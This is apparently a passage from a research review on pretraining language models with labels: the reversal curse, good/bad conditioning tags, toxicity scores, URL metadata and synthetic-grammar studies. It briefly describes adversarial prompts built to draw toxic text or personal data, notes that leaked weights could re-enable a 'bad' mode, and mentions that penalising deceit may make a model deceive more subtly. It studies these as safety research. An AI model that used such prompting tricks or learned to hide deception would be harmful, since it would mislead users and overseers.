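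Wang and Sun suggest two reasons for the reversal curse. A model may represent a person differently when the name is in the input than when it has to predict the name, so what it learns in one case doesn't carry over to the other. They also suggest that overlapping names activate some of the same parts of the network, so learning about one person disrupts what the model has learned about another. When they changed the model to predict a representation of the person instead of the name's tokens, it learned to reverse facts, though less well when more people shared names. Adding a memory layer that kept similar names apart improved the results further. Both changes required the researchers to know in advance where in the network each concept would be.

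Wang and Sun's model learned its vectors, which may have allowed it to connect the two roles. This may explain why their positive result differs from that of Zhu and colleagues, whose small model was also trained on many pairs in both orders but had fixed vectors.

### Repairs

The obvious fix for the reversal curse is to train on reversed text as well. Kitouni and colleagues tested this and other methods on artificial key-value pairs, in which the keys and values were each several tokens long.

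| Training method | Key to value (%) | Value to key (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, left to right | 100 | 0 |
| The same, plus text with its tokens reversed | 100 | 0 |
| Filling in blanks, with a fixed share of tokens hidden | 21 | 22 |
| Filling in blanks, with a random share hidden | 100 | 100 |

Reversing the tokens fails because it also reverses the names. The model learns to go from the film to "Barrington Daphne", while a question about the film needs "Daphne Barrington". In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reverse the text but keep names and other chosen phrases intact. They train the model on each text once in each direction. They report far better results on reversal tasks than with standard training for the same amount of computation.

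Reversed text can also teach false facts, because "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply "Bob likes Alice". When Kitouni and colleagues reversed one-way relationships without marking them as reversed, the model confused the two directions in 44 per cent of its answers. Adding marker tokens around the reversed text brought accuracy to 100 per cent in both directions. The markers acted as labels that let the model distinguish reversed text from ordinary text.

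Training a model to fill in blanks helps against the reversal curse if it gives the model practice predicting the earlier part of a statement from the later part. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0. Fine-tuning Llama with a method called BICO raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

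Coda-Forno and colleagues found that such methods work only when the model has to predict the first name in a sentence from the words that follow it. They gave a left-to-right model a copy of each sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the full sentence, and trained it only on the full one. If the copy lacks "Daphne Barrington" but contains the film, the model has the film in its context when it predicts her name. On invented celebrities, this gave 45.0 per cent accuracy in reverse, compared with 86.4 per cent for BERT, which reads in both directions. On nonsense words, accuracy was 16.7 per cent, compared with 60.2 per cent for BERT. When the researchers never blanked out the first name, accuracy fell to 0 in every case.

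They also compared the models' internal representations of each fact and its reverse and found no sign that the two shared an entry. The repaired models seemed to have stored the reverse as an additional fact.

Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order, suffer less from the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to predict A from B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this puts the blank before B, whereas a reversed question puts it after B. They show that in a one-layer model B adds α × Y to the score for A, where α is the attention from the blank to B and Y is how strongly B suggests A. Only α depends on the positions of the blank and B, so training with the blank in front strengthens a weight that the model can reuse when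 the blank comes after. Experiments on two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, fit this account. It is also consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding, since the weight from B to A is still separate from the one from A to B.

These gains shrink on natural text. When Kitouni and colleagues trained models of 100 million parameters on Wikipedia passages, hiding a random share of tokens raised accuracy on reversed questions from 4.3 to 7.9 per cent but lowered it on forward questions from 14 to 11 per cent. A model trained only from right to left, such as *LEDOM* (2025), can complete inverse relations that forward models miss, but it also predicts in only one direction.

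### Tags on reliable and unreliable definitions

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest test of whether labels behave like facts. It uses tags that mark whether a statement is reliable.

The researchers took questions and answers about 4,000 famous people and replaced many of the names with random strings as aliases. A question might ask what xyz did, and the answer would be "Queen". Separate documents defined the aliases in the form "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag and the rest means that xyz is Cleopatra. The two tags were also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag contradicted them.

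The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on this material. They then trained it further on definitions of new aliases, this time without questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. The model had learned from the first round what the tags meant, and this changed how much it learned from new definitions in the second.

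They repeated the experiment with the tag, the alias and the person's name in all six orders. The table shows in which orders the reliable tag helped, both for questions about who an alias was and for questions about details such as occupation or nationality.

| Order of the definition | Helped with "who is xyz?" | Helped with details |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, alias, person | Yes | Yes |
| Alias, tag, person | Yes | Yes |
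| Alias, person, tag | No | Yes, but less |
| Person, alias, tag | No | Apparently, perhaps for another reason |
| Tag, person, alias | No | No |
| Person, tag, alias | No | No |

When the alias comes after the person, the model learns to go from Cleopatra to xyz, but answering the questions requires going from xyz to Cleopatra. This is the ordinary reversal curse. The model learns little in the direction the questions test, so the tag can have little effect.

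The third row is more informative about labels. The alias still comes before the person, so the model can learn the association it needs, but it predicts the person's name before the tag appears. In this order, the tag made no difference to naming the person and a smaller difference to the other questions. That smaller effect might come from the tag's own loss, whose gradient reaches back through the definition, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test this.

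They did test whether the model retained the tag. After the first round, they asked it about each alias and trained a simple classifier on its hidden states to identify the tag in that alias's definition. The classifier did no better than chance when the tag had come first, but succeeded when the order was alias, tag, person. Only the latter order had trained the model to predict the tag from the alias. The tag affected what the model learned about the person in both orders, even though the classifier could not detect it afterwards when it had come first. One would expect interleaved commentary to be both used and retained, like a tag in the middle.

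The model could also rely too heavily on a tag. When the tags were right 95 per cent of the time, it learned more from false definitions with the reliable tag than from true ones with the unreliable tag. A developer whose classifier mislabels some text could face the same problem. The model did better on questions about who an alias referred to with a new tag than with the reliable one, and the researchers don't know why.

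### How labels differ from single facts

Each of these definitions concerns one person, whereas a value label such as "Bad." goes with millions of texts. A model can't learn the label by memorising a pair, so it has to learn what the texts have in common. For the same reason, the reverse direction should take less training. Reversing one fact about one person teaches a model almost nothing about the next person, but if a developer put the label after a small share of the texts, the model would practise predicting the label from the text, and what it learned might well apply to all the others.

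There are also far fewer labels than texts, so a model trained with labels in front can classify a finished text by trying each label. Multiple-choice questions help with reversed facts for the same reason, since they supply the candidates and the model only has to work in the direction it was trained on. A model trained with labels at the end can't search through texts this way to find one that fits a given label, because there are too many to try.

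The reversal curse applies to associations that a model must retrieve from its parameters. When a label is in the context window, a capable model can use it in either direction, just as GPT-3 could reverse a statement in its prompt. For example, it can report a tag it has read at the top of a document.

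## Good and bad tags placed before the text

The simplest value label is a tag that marks text as good or bad. It developed from labels that recorded only where a text came from. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, with a control code such as "Wikipedia", "Books" or "Horror" at the start of every sequence. A user could then choose a code to get matching text. Given the opening "My neighbor is", the model wrote about a neighbour who was a jerk when the code was for a relationships forum, and about a neighbour threatening to sue when the code was for a legal forum.

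Some of the codes were close to value signals. For example, a user could add a rating to the code for product reviews and get a review that matched the rating. Keskar and colleagues also used the codes to find which source a text most resembled, by comparing how probable the text was under each code. This uses Bayes' rule in the same way as the insult example.

Four years later, Korbak and colleagues put a judgment where the source had been.

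### How conditional training works

Korbak and colleagues split each document into sentences, or lines in the case of code, and gave each one an automatic score. If the score reached a threshold, they put a "good" token in front of the sentence, and otherwise a "bad" token. The library post would become:

*Good.* The library closes at six on Fridays. *Bad.* Only an idiot would miss the sign. *Good.* Bring your card.

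They then trained the model with the ordinary next-token loss on everything, including the tags. If cᵢ is the tag and xᵢ the sentence after it, the loss is

L = −Σ [log p(cᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) + log p(xᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)]

The first term trains the model to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad, and the second trains it to write a sentence of that kind. Without constraints on its output, the model would produce bad tags about as often as they appear in its training text, and would write bad sentences after them. The researchers therefore started each output with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero at every step.

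In the tests on toxicity and personal data, the researchers blocked the model from writing either good or bad tags, so the only tag was the one at the start. For code, they blocked only the bad tag, let the model write a good tag before each new line, and deleted the tags afterwards. They also left a random 1 per cent of the training sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability with almost no loss of alignment.

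### Five methods on three tasks

The three tasks were to avoid offensive text, avoid revealing personal data, and write Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide. Every model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, taken from 1.95 million documents for the first two tasks and 1.5 million Python files for the third.

Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary training with five methods that use the scores. The table also gives each model's average result on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after fine-tuning on them. An untrained network of the same size averaged 53.4.

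| Method | What happens to bad text | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The model learns it like any other text | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | The model learns it after a bad tag | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Documents with a low average score drop out | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | The loss pushes its probability down | 68.8 | 72.9 |
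| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less in the loss | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | It counts for less if it scores below the model's own estimate | 66.0 | 72.7 |

The researchers generated 4,096 texts from each model and scored them. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. Conditional training also had the lowest score on personal data, but filtering did better on code style. With both methods, the scores were still falling when training ended.

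Conditional training did little harm to general ability, at least on ordinary language. The difference of 0.7 points on GLUE in the toxicity models is within the noise, and the tagged models were slightly better than the ordinary ones at guessing the last word of a passage, though they wrote somewhat less varied text. On HumanEval, a test of whether generated code works, conditional training did worse than ordinary training. Only filtering matched ordinary training when a model had 100 attempts at each problem.

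Korbak and colleagues mainly measured ability by how closely a model's probabilities matched GPT-3's, and by that measure filtering did the most harm on code. This is hard to reconcile with filtering's result on the test of working code. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with GPT-3 favours models trained in the ordinary way, as GPT-3 was, so the test of working code is probably the better guide.

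### Where to set the threshold

The threshold between good and bad text determines what the tags mean. Korbak and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for conditional training and for filtering, and chose among them by misalignment score and similarity to GPT-3. A sentence counted as bad if it contained any detected personal data, as did a line of code with any detected style violation. The toxicity cut-off was a score of 0.00056, so only about the safest 5 per cent of sentences counted as good.

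The "bad" tag in the toxicity experiment therefore covered mostly harmless text, and "good" meant something closer to "exceptionally mild". The model still tended to write toxic text after the "bad" tag because nearly all the toxic sentences carried it. A higher threshold makes the "good" text safer but less varied, which may be why the tagged models' writing was also less varied. Filtering used a looser cut-off, keeping about the best quarter of the documents and repeating them to fill the token budget. That repetition may explain some of the loss in ability from filtering.

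### Hostile prompts

A model that is polite when it writes freely may still turn rude when someone provokes it. To test this, the researchers had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, write prompts likely to draw a bad response. Over ten rounds, the most successful prompts tended to become the examples for the next round. The good tag came before every prompt, so InstructGPT couldn't remove it.

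On toxicity and personal data, the conditionally trained model's average score after ten rounds was up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. The scores for all five methods kept rising from round to round, with no sign of levelling off.

Results on the single worst prompts are less favourable. On the worst prompt for toxicity, the ordinary model's average score was 0.96 and the tagged model's was 0.16. But on the worst prompt for personal data, the tagged model did worse, at 0.058 against 0.036. That prompt was a list of made-up email addresses, which the model presumably continued with more addresses. A good tag at the start generally makes such a continuation less likely, but a strong enough pattern in the prompt can outweigh it.

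### Tags in fine-tuning alone

Developers usually add preferences after pretraining. To compare this with adding them during pretraining, Korbak and colleagues stopped ordinary training after 50 or 90 per cent of the tokens and used the rest for fine-tuning with each of the five methods. None of the resulting models matched the one trained conditionally from the start. On personal data, where a lower score is better, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with the longer fine-tuning and 0.0023 with the shorter. Under attack, the fine-tuned model was as bad after one round as the fully tagged model was after ten.

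The fine-tuned models had far more feedback than was normal at the time, when other developers spent less than 2 per cent of their training budget on fine-tuning. But the two new tokens made the models worse for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, about a third of the shorter run. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning, because it did worse than the other methods when they tried it. The experiment therefore shows that tags work better when used from the start of training than when added at the end, but it doesn't compare them with the reinforcement learning that developers now use.

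### A tag for each sentence or for each document

Earlier work on conditional training put one label on each document. Korbak and colleagues report that tagging single sentences or lines worked "substantially better", but give no figures.

Part of the reason may be accuracy, since a sentence tag can mark the insult in the library post as bad without also marking the opening hours.

Sentence tags can also change within a text, so a model can train on good sentences that follow bad ones. In the library post, "Bring your card" is tagged good even though it follows an insult. Such examples are useful for a model whose user may be rude to it. With document tags, most polite sentences that follow an insult would be in texts tagged "Bad.", so the model would have few examples tagged good in which the text becomes polite again after an insult.

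Distance also matters. During training, a sentence tag is never more than a sentence away from the words it describes, whereas a document tag may have to influence words thousands of tokens later. Liu and colleagues' translation experiments suggest that models give less weight to an instruction the further back it is. However, in two of their three tests, Korbak and colleagues blocked all tags after the first, so the first tag had to influence up to 128 tokens of text. It evidently did, but these results don't show whether it would still work over several pages.

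Labeling small units has drawbacks too. Whether a line of code breaks the style guide can depend on the lines above it, and a misleading argument may consist of sentences that are each harmless. Labels for whole documents can also hold more detail. Rallio put a set of descriptive tags and a short synopsis at the top of each training text and fine-tuned open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters on these texts. In a demonstration, the same model acts as a helpful or a very unhelpful chatbot depending on the tags, but there are no measurements to compare with those for sentence tags.

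### Toxicity scores and written instructions

A label can also be a number or a phrase. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, using models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They cut their training text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial tool. One set of models trained on text with a score in front of some samples, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and another on text with a phrase instead, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Samples that scored 0.5 or more, about 4 per cent of the total, counted as toxic, and those below 0.1 as non-toxic. The samples in between had no label.

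The researchers then gave each model about 100,000 sentence openings, with the non-toxic label in front, and generated 25 continuations of each. They counted how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. Compared with ordinary training, the written phrases lowered this rate by 61 per cent, and the scores lowered it by 54 per cent. Replacing the toxic samples with clean ones lowered it by only 17 per cent. In a larger model, with 8.3 billion parameters, phrases lowered the rate by 69.5 per cent and replacement lowered it by 19.6 per cent. Most of the labels' benefit depended on putting the non-toxic one in front of the prompt.

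The scores in this comparison had only two values, 0.1 for every non-toxic sample and 0.5 for every toxic one. When Prabhumoye and colleagues used the exact scores to two decimal places in their smallest model, the reduction shrank from 36 to 7 per cent. Exact scores probably work less well because they spread the same evidence over dozens of labels, and the model has to learn that 0.03 and 0.04 mean nearly the same thing. With only two labels, the model sees many more examples of each.

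Whether phrases are better than two-value scores is less clear, because the phrase models had a non-toxic label on 31 per cent of their samples and the score models on only 17 per cent. More labels helped the phrase models but, in a small test, didn't help the score models, so the wording itself may have made some difference.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, later tried versions of both methods on a model with 1 billion parameters and got mixed results. On prompts about minorities and other groups, average toxicity (on a scale from 0 to 100) fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with scores and 19.0 with phrases. On a sample of the openings that Prabhumoye and colleagues had used, it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 with scores and 30.1 with phrases. The two studies measured toxicity differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a drop of 3 per cent is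 much smaller than the earlier drop of 61 per cent.

### The case for keeping bad text

A developer who has labelled the bad text could delete it, but strict filtering removes much of the data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), three increasingly strict toxicity filters keep 85, 57 and 22 per cent of the documents in a large web collection.

In *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* (2023), an essay on Korbak and colleagues' results, Roger Dearnaley argues for tagging bad text instead of removing it. A model that has never seen bad behaviour has to guess what to do when a prompt leads towards it. If the bad text stays in with a tag, the model learns to tell bad behaviour from good, and the developer can keep it to good behaviour by blocking it from generating the tag. The probability that the model gives the tag just before the block also serves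 as a warning, because it shows how close the model came to switching to bad behaviour.

Dearnaley extends the idea to separate tags for deceit, anger, criminality and so on. A developer could allow the anger tag in fiction and block it in customer service, without retraining the model. Labelling the training text would be fairly easy for a classifier, because the people who wrote the text weren't trying to fool one. Penalising a capable model for deceit in its own output is riskier, because the model may learn to deceive more subtly.

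The evidence supports only part of this. Filtering was usually the best or second-best method for behaviour in Korbak and colleagues' tests, so a model can behave fairly well without having seen the worst text. Deleting toxic text also doesn't always make a model worse at recognising it. When Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced toxic samples with clean ones, the models got 2.5 per cent better at detecting offensive text, compared with 1.3 per cent for the models trained with phrases. When they removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, detection got 8 per cent worse, a large drop for a loss of 2.5 per cent of the documents. The difference between the two results remains unexplained.

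Li and colleagues provide stronger support for keeping bad text, although their method doesn't need tags. They added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to a fixed amount of clean text. When 4chan posts made up 10 per cent of the training data, the model's average toxicity on the prompts about groups rose from 41.4 to 49.5. They then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting some of the models' internal activations during generation. Weak steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity to 16.3 and the clean model's only to 36.3, and the two models had almost the same loss on ordinary text. The researchers think a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more separately from other concepts, so a developer can suppress it with less damage. This supports Dearnaley's claim that a model benefits from learning about bad text, but suggests that labels aren't the only way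 to use what it learns.

### What the bad tag leaves behind

A model trained on tagged bad text can still write bad text. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who puts the toxic label in front of a prompt will get toxic text. If the label is a special token, a developer can strip it from users' messages, but if it is an ordinary sentence such as "This is a toxic post.", the developer can't easily stop users from typing it or a paraphrase.

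Readers of Dearnaley's essay raised the same problem, that a bug or a leak of the model's parameters could turn the bad mode on. A developer could delete the bad token before release, but the knowledge behind it would remain, and someone with the parameters could train a new token to reach that knowledge. Dearnaley agrees that publishing a model with a working criminality tag would be unwise, and suggests first training a copy in which the tag is permanently off.

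Deletion is better than tagging for text that is harmful because of what it teaches, such as instructions for a weapon. An insult, by contrast, is harmful mainly when a model repeats it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing medical tokens set the largest models back in medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. Tagging does not have this effect, because a tag is meant to let the model learn the text.

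Noisy labels are a problem whether a developer deletes bad documents or tags them. Minder and colleagues had a stronger model recheck 975 documents that their safety classifier had put in its most severe category. The stronger model confirmed that rating for 2.7 per cent of them and judged 61 per cent harmless. The wrongly flagged documents were typically source code, chemical safety sheets and records of who owns a web address. Deleting them would lose useful text, and tagging them as bad would mislead the model in the same way as the tag on the post about *The Idiot*.

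The classifiers must also distinguish bad behaviour from discussion of it. One reader of Dearnaley's essay objected that a model barred from the bad tag couldn't explain why something is bad or warn of a danger. Dearnaley's answer is to tag a lie as deceit, but not an honest report that someone lied. A toxicity scorer that reacts mainly to offensive words would miss this distinction and teach the model to avoid the subject.

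### Later uses of the tag

The 2023 experiments used models far smaller than today's, and few researchers have repeated them at a larger scale. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that little is known about how the method scales with model size or the complexity of the preferences. The main evidence from a large model comes from Google's PaLM 2 (2023), where labels on only a fraction of the pretraining documents greatly reduced toxicity.

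Other researchers have changed the label or its position. Gao and colleagues reused Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test. They found that putting a Wikipedia address in front of the text made a model's output less toxic, especially if the model had been trained with addresses. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful documents to explain the harm, and inserted a tag at random places within harmful text.

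*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* uses a special token for harmful examples mainly as a detector. As the model writes, a search program keeps several candidate continuations and drops any that make the harmful token likely. This resembles Dearnaley's warning light. The models were safest with this search when the safety measures, which included examples of refusals, began at the start of pretraining, but with ordinary generation they were safest when the measures began partway through.

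Some developers of current models still delete unwanted text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual and other "not safe for work" content out of the pretraining text, removing sensitive personal data, and training Beam on safety principles afterwards.

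## Source and quality metadata placed before the text

Unlike good and bad tags, a web address can be added without a person or program judging the text, and it still gives the model evidence about whose text it is and how reliable it is. Gao and colleagues point out that web pages about Tim Cook, the Apple executive, range from biographies to jokes about his surname. A model trained on both without labels has to infer the kind of page from its words.

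Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe this for a training set that mixes Wikipedia with the forum site Reddit. If s is the source, the probability of the next token is

p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = Σₛ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, s) p(s | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The last factor is the model's estimate of the source, which it needs only when no source label precedes the text. Whoever writes the preceding text controls this estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next word is an insult 2 per cent of the time on Reddit and almost never on Wikipedia. If a few chatty sentences raise the estimated probability of Reddit from 10 to 90 per cent, the probability of an insult rises from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent.

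A text's source can also affect how much a model learns from it, as the experiment with reliability tags on invented aliases showed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated that experiment with Pythia models of several sizes. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Korbak and colleagues' models had only 124 million parameters, but researchers have tested source labels on much larger models.

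### Web addresses and a cooldown

Gao and colleagues call their method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90 per cent of training, each document follows a line giving only its source's domain name, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", and a blank line. The model trains on the document's tokens but not on those of the URL line, because including them made the model slightly worse in early trials. For the last 10 per cent, the cooldown, the documents appear without URL lines. Nothing else changes, and the learning rate continues on its existing schedule.

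The main experiment evaluated a model with 1.6 billion parameters on ten tests of knowledge and common sense. Each prompt contained five worked examples and no address.

| Training | Tokens (billions) | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 | 55.7 |
| Ordinary, on documents that a quality classifier selected | 160 | 56.0 |
| Ordinary, for longer | 240 | 56.7 |
| MeCo | 160 | 56.7 |

MeCo matched ordinary training with a third less data. It also improved models of 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, though the smallest gained the least. It worked on three collections of web text.

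The scores differ by one percentage point, a smaller gain than the saving suggests. The gain also varied by test. MeCo added 5.2 points on a set of elementary science questions and 3.3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but lost 1.6 on questions about social situations. It didn't make the model better at predicting ordinary text. Each model was trained only once, although the researchers estimate that chance variation is small.

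With no cooldown, addresses stayed in front of every document to the end and the average fell to 50.3, because the model had never trained on text without them. Spreading the unlabelled 10 per cent evenly through training gave 56.4, nearly as high as with the cooldown. A cooldown of 10 to 20 per cent worked best.

### Prompting with a chosen address

After the cooldown, the model can still use a web address in the prompt. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for the science questions. Adding these addresses raised MeCo's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, but the ordinary model's only from 55.7 to 55.8.

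The choice of web address made more difference when the prompt had no worked examples. On a test of common sense, MeCo scored 54.7 per cent with no address, 53.6 with 4chan's address, and 60.9 with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. The 4chan address lowered the score much less than the Fact Monster address raised it.

To measure toxicity, the researchers generated 4,096 texts from each model, with and without Wikipedia's address in front. The address reduced toxicity in both models, but it had a larger effect on MeCo. With the address, MeCo's average toxicity was several times lower than the ordinary model's without it. The models wrote freely in this test, so the result doesn't show whether the address would still reduce toxicity when a prompt is hostile.

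A model trained without labels can still use a web address in its prompt, because it has seen many addresses in web text. To measure what training on labels adds, an experimenter has to put the same label in the prompts of this model and the one trained with labels. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) did this in *MAPLE* with news articles, putting the web address, country and continent in front of each one. They then asked questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and checked whether a model shifted towards the right answer for each of two countries.

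A 3-billion-parameter model trained with labels did this for 24.1 per cent of the pairs, compared with 21.4 per cent for one trained without them. At 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8 and 6.0 per cent. Most of the ability therefore came from having the country in the prompt, and training with labels added a little.

### Which labels speed learning

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* confirmed that web addresses help but didn't reproduce MeCo's gain. Its experiments used 1.5-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens of educational web text. MeCo and ordinary training both averaged 46.7 per cent. With full web addresses on 90 per cent of the text throughout training, the model scored 47.8 per cent, and it matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens. The MeCo result may differ from the original because the data, model and testing software were different.

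The first experiments found no such benefit from quality scores or topics. Fan and colleagues then tried more detailed versions of both, with the same model size and amount of text.

| Label in front | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| The part after the domain name | 46.9 |
| "https://" only | 46.6 |
| Quality score with three levels | 46.6 |
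| Two-digit quality score | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in a language model's own words | 47.3 |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

The two-digit quality score saved as much training as the address, and the free-form topics saved about half as much. Fan and colleagues conclude that a label has to be detailed to speed learning, but detail can't be the whole explanation. The fixed list allows 576 combinations of topic and format, far more than there are two-digit scores, yet it didn't help.

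The meaning of the label seems to matter less. Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string and got the same average score as with real names. The strings still show which documents come from the same site. They suggest that the model may learn to favour useful groups of documents, or may simply better organise what it learns. But an invented address such as factquizmaster.com can steer a model only if it has learned what the words in addresses mean.

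The five new tokens give no information about the document, yet the model learned to attend to them differently in high-quality and low-quality documents. This means it had partly learned to distinguish quality on its own.

A lower training loss does not reliably indicate these benefits. Full addresses reduce the loss unusually fast, but Fan and colleagues attribute this to copying, because the end of an address often contains words from the page. Attention also doesn't show which part of an address is useful, since the model attended heavily to "https://", which made no difference to its scores.

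Labels can also interfere with each other. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, adding a three-level quality score to the address cut the average from 47.8 to 46.1, below ordinary training. Adding the two-digit score instead sped up early learning, but the advantage had disappeared by the end. A developer who adds a value label to text that already has a source label can't assume that the benefits will add up.

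### Which labels steer what the model writes

The labels that speed learning aren't necessarily the best for steering. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* strengthens the effect of a label by comparing the scores that the model gives each possible next token with and without it:

guided score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

Setting γ to 1 is the same as putting the label in the prompt, and a higher value exaggerates the label's effect. The researchers mostly used 1.5 and had GPT-4o grade continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

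On the health prompts, the model trained with topics and formats scored 8.01 without a label, 8.26 with a suitable label, and 9.07 with guidance. An ordinary model scored only 7.66 with the same guidance. Topics steered the model well even though they hadn't sped up learning.

The label "Quality Score: 5", the closest to a value label, had mixed results. With guidance, the model trained on quality scores did better than the ordinary model on health (8.69 against 8.09) but worse on history (6.45 against 7.04). The ordinary model could evidently make some use of the phrase without having trained on it.

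Strong guidance can also make a model write nonsense. With a label for fashion blogs and γ set to 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

### Protecting knowledge from junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a mark on good text can limit the harm from bad text in the same training set. They trained models on short biographies of invented people and measured how many bits of biographical fact the models stored per parameter. One eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, each repeated 100 times in varied wording. The rest came from junk biographies about people from a pool of 100 million others, most of whom appeared at most once.

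After 100 appearances, the junk cut the models' capacity for useful facts to a twentieth of what it was without junk. Even after 1,000 appearances, capacity was 1.3 times lower than after 100 appearances without junk. When the researchers put one special token in front of every useful biography, capacity after 100 appearances rose to half of what it was without junk. After 300 appearances, the models stored as much as they had after 100 without junk.

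Nobody told the models that the token meant "useful". A biography of someone who will appear again otherwise looks just like one of someone who won't, so the token presumably lets the model learn that only some biographies are worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and suggest that models can learn on their own which sites are informative if every document starts with its domain name.

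Marking the junk instead also worked. The paper describes this as less practical because junk comes from many different websites, but a developer with a classifier could put the same "bad" tag on all of it, so the experiment has some bearing on value labels. However, this junk was harmful only because it took up the model's capacity. It wasn't false or abusive, and junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no damage even when unmarked.

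### An experiment with hidden grammars

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied how a model trained with labels performs without them. They used artificial sentences whose source they knew exactly.

Each sentence started as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, a rule replaced each symbol with two or three new ones, and the symbols after the fifth round formed the sentence. Each round had two possible sets of rules, and the researchers chose between them at random for every sentence, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible sources. The label in front of the sentence listed some or all of the five choices.

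Some of the 12-layer models trained without labels, and the others trained with labels that gave the first choice, the first three or the first five. In the labelled runs, half of the sentences had blanks in place of the label, and the loss never included the label. After training, each model received the beginnings of sentences, with blanks in front, and completed them. The table gives the percentage of completed sentences that obeyed the rules.

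| Choices in the label during training | 1-token prompt | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| First | 20.0 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| First three | 0.0 | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| All five | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

With five-token prompts, the models trained with three or five choices in the label failed almost completely. With 25-token prompts, the models trained with one or three choices did better than the model trained without labels. For the model trained with full labels, the longer prompt removed the disadvantage but never gave a clear advantage.

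The explanation follows from the same sum as in the Wikipedia and Reddit example. If x is the prompt, y the continuation and j the hidden source, then

p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) p(j | x)

Labels give the model practice in continuing a sentence from a known source, p(y | x, j), but leave it with less practice in inferring the source from the text, p(j | x). The model can therefore benefit from what it learned with labels when a prompt is long enough to contain clues that make the source easy to infer, but not when the prompt is short.

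Higuchi and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to read the hidden choices from the models' internal states. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five choices in the label, but they could recover the choices from the model trained without labels. By 50 or 100 tokens, most of this difference had disappeared.

When the labels were absent, all four models had almost the same next-token loss, even on the fifth token. This is puzzling because a model that can't infer the source should also predict the next token worse. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that better continuations offset worse inference, but that doesn't explain why one model completes 81 per cent of sentences correctly while another with almost the same loss gets none right.

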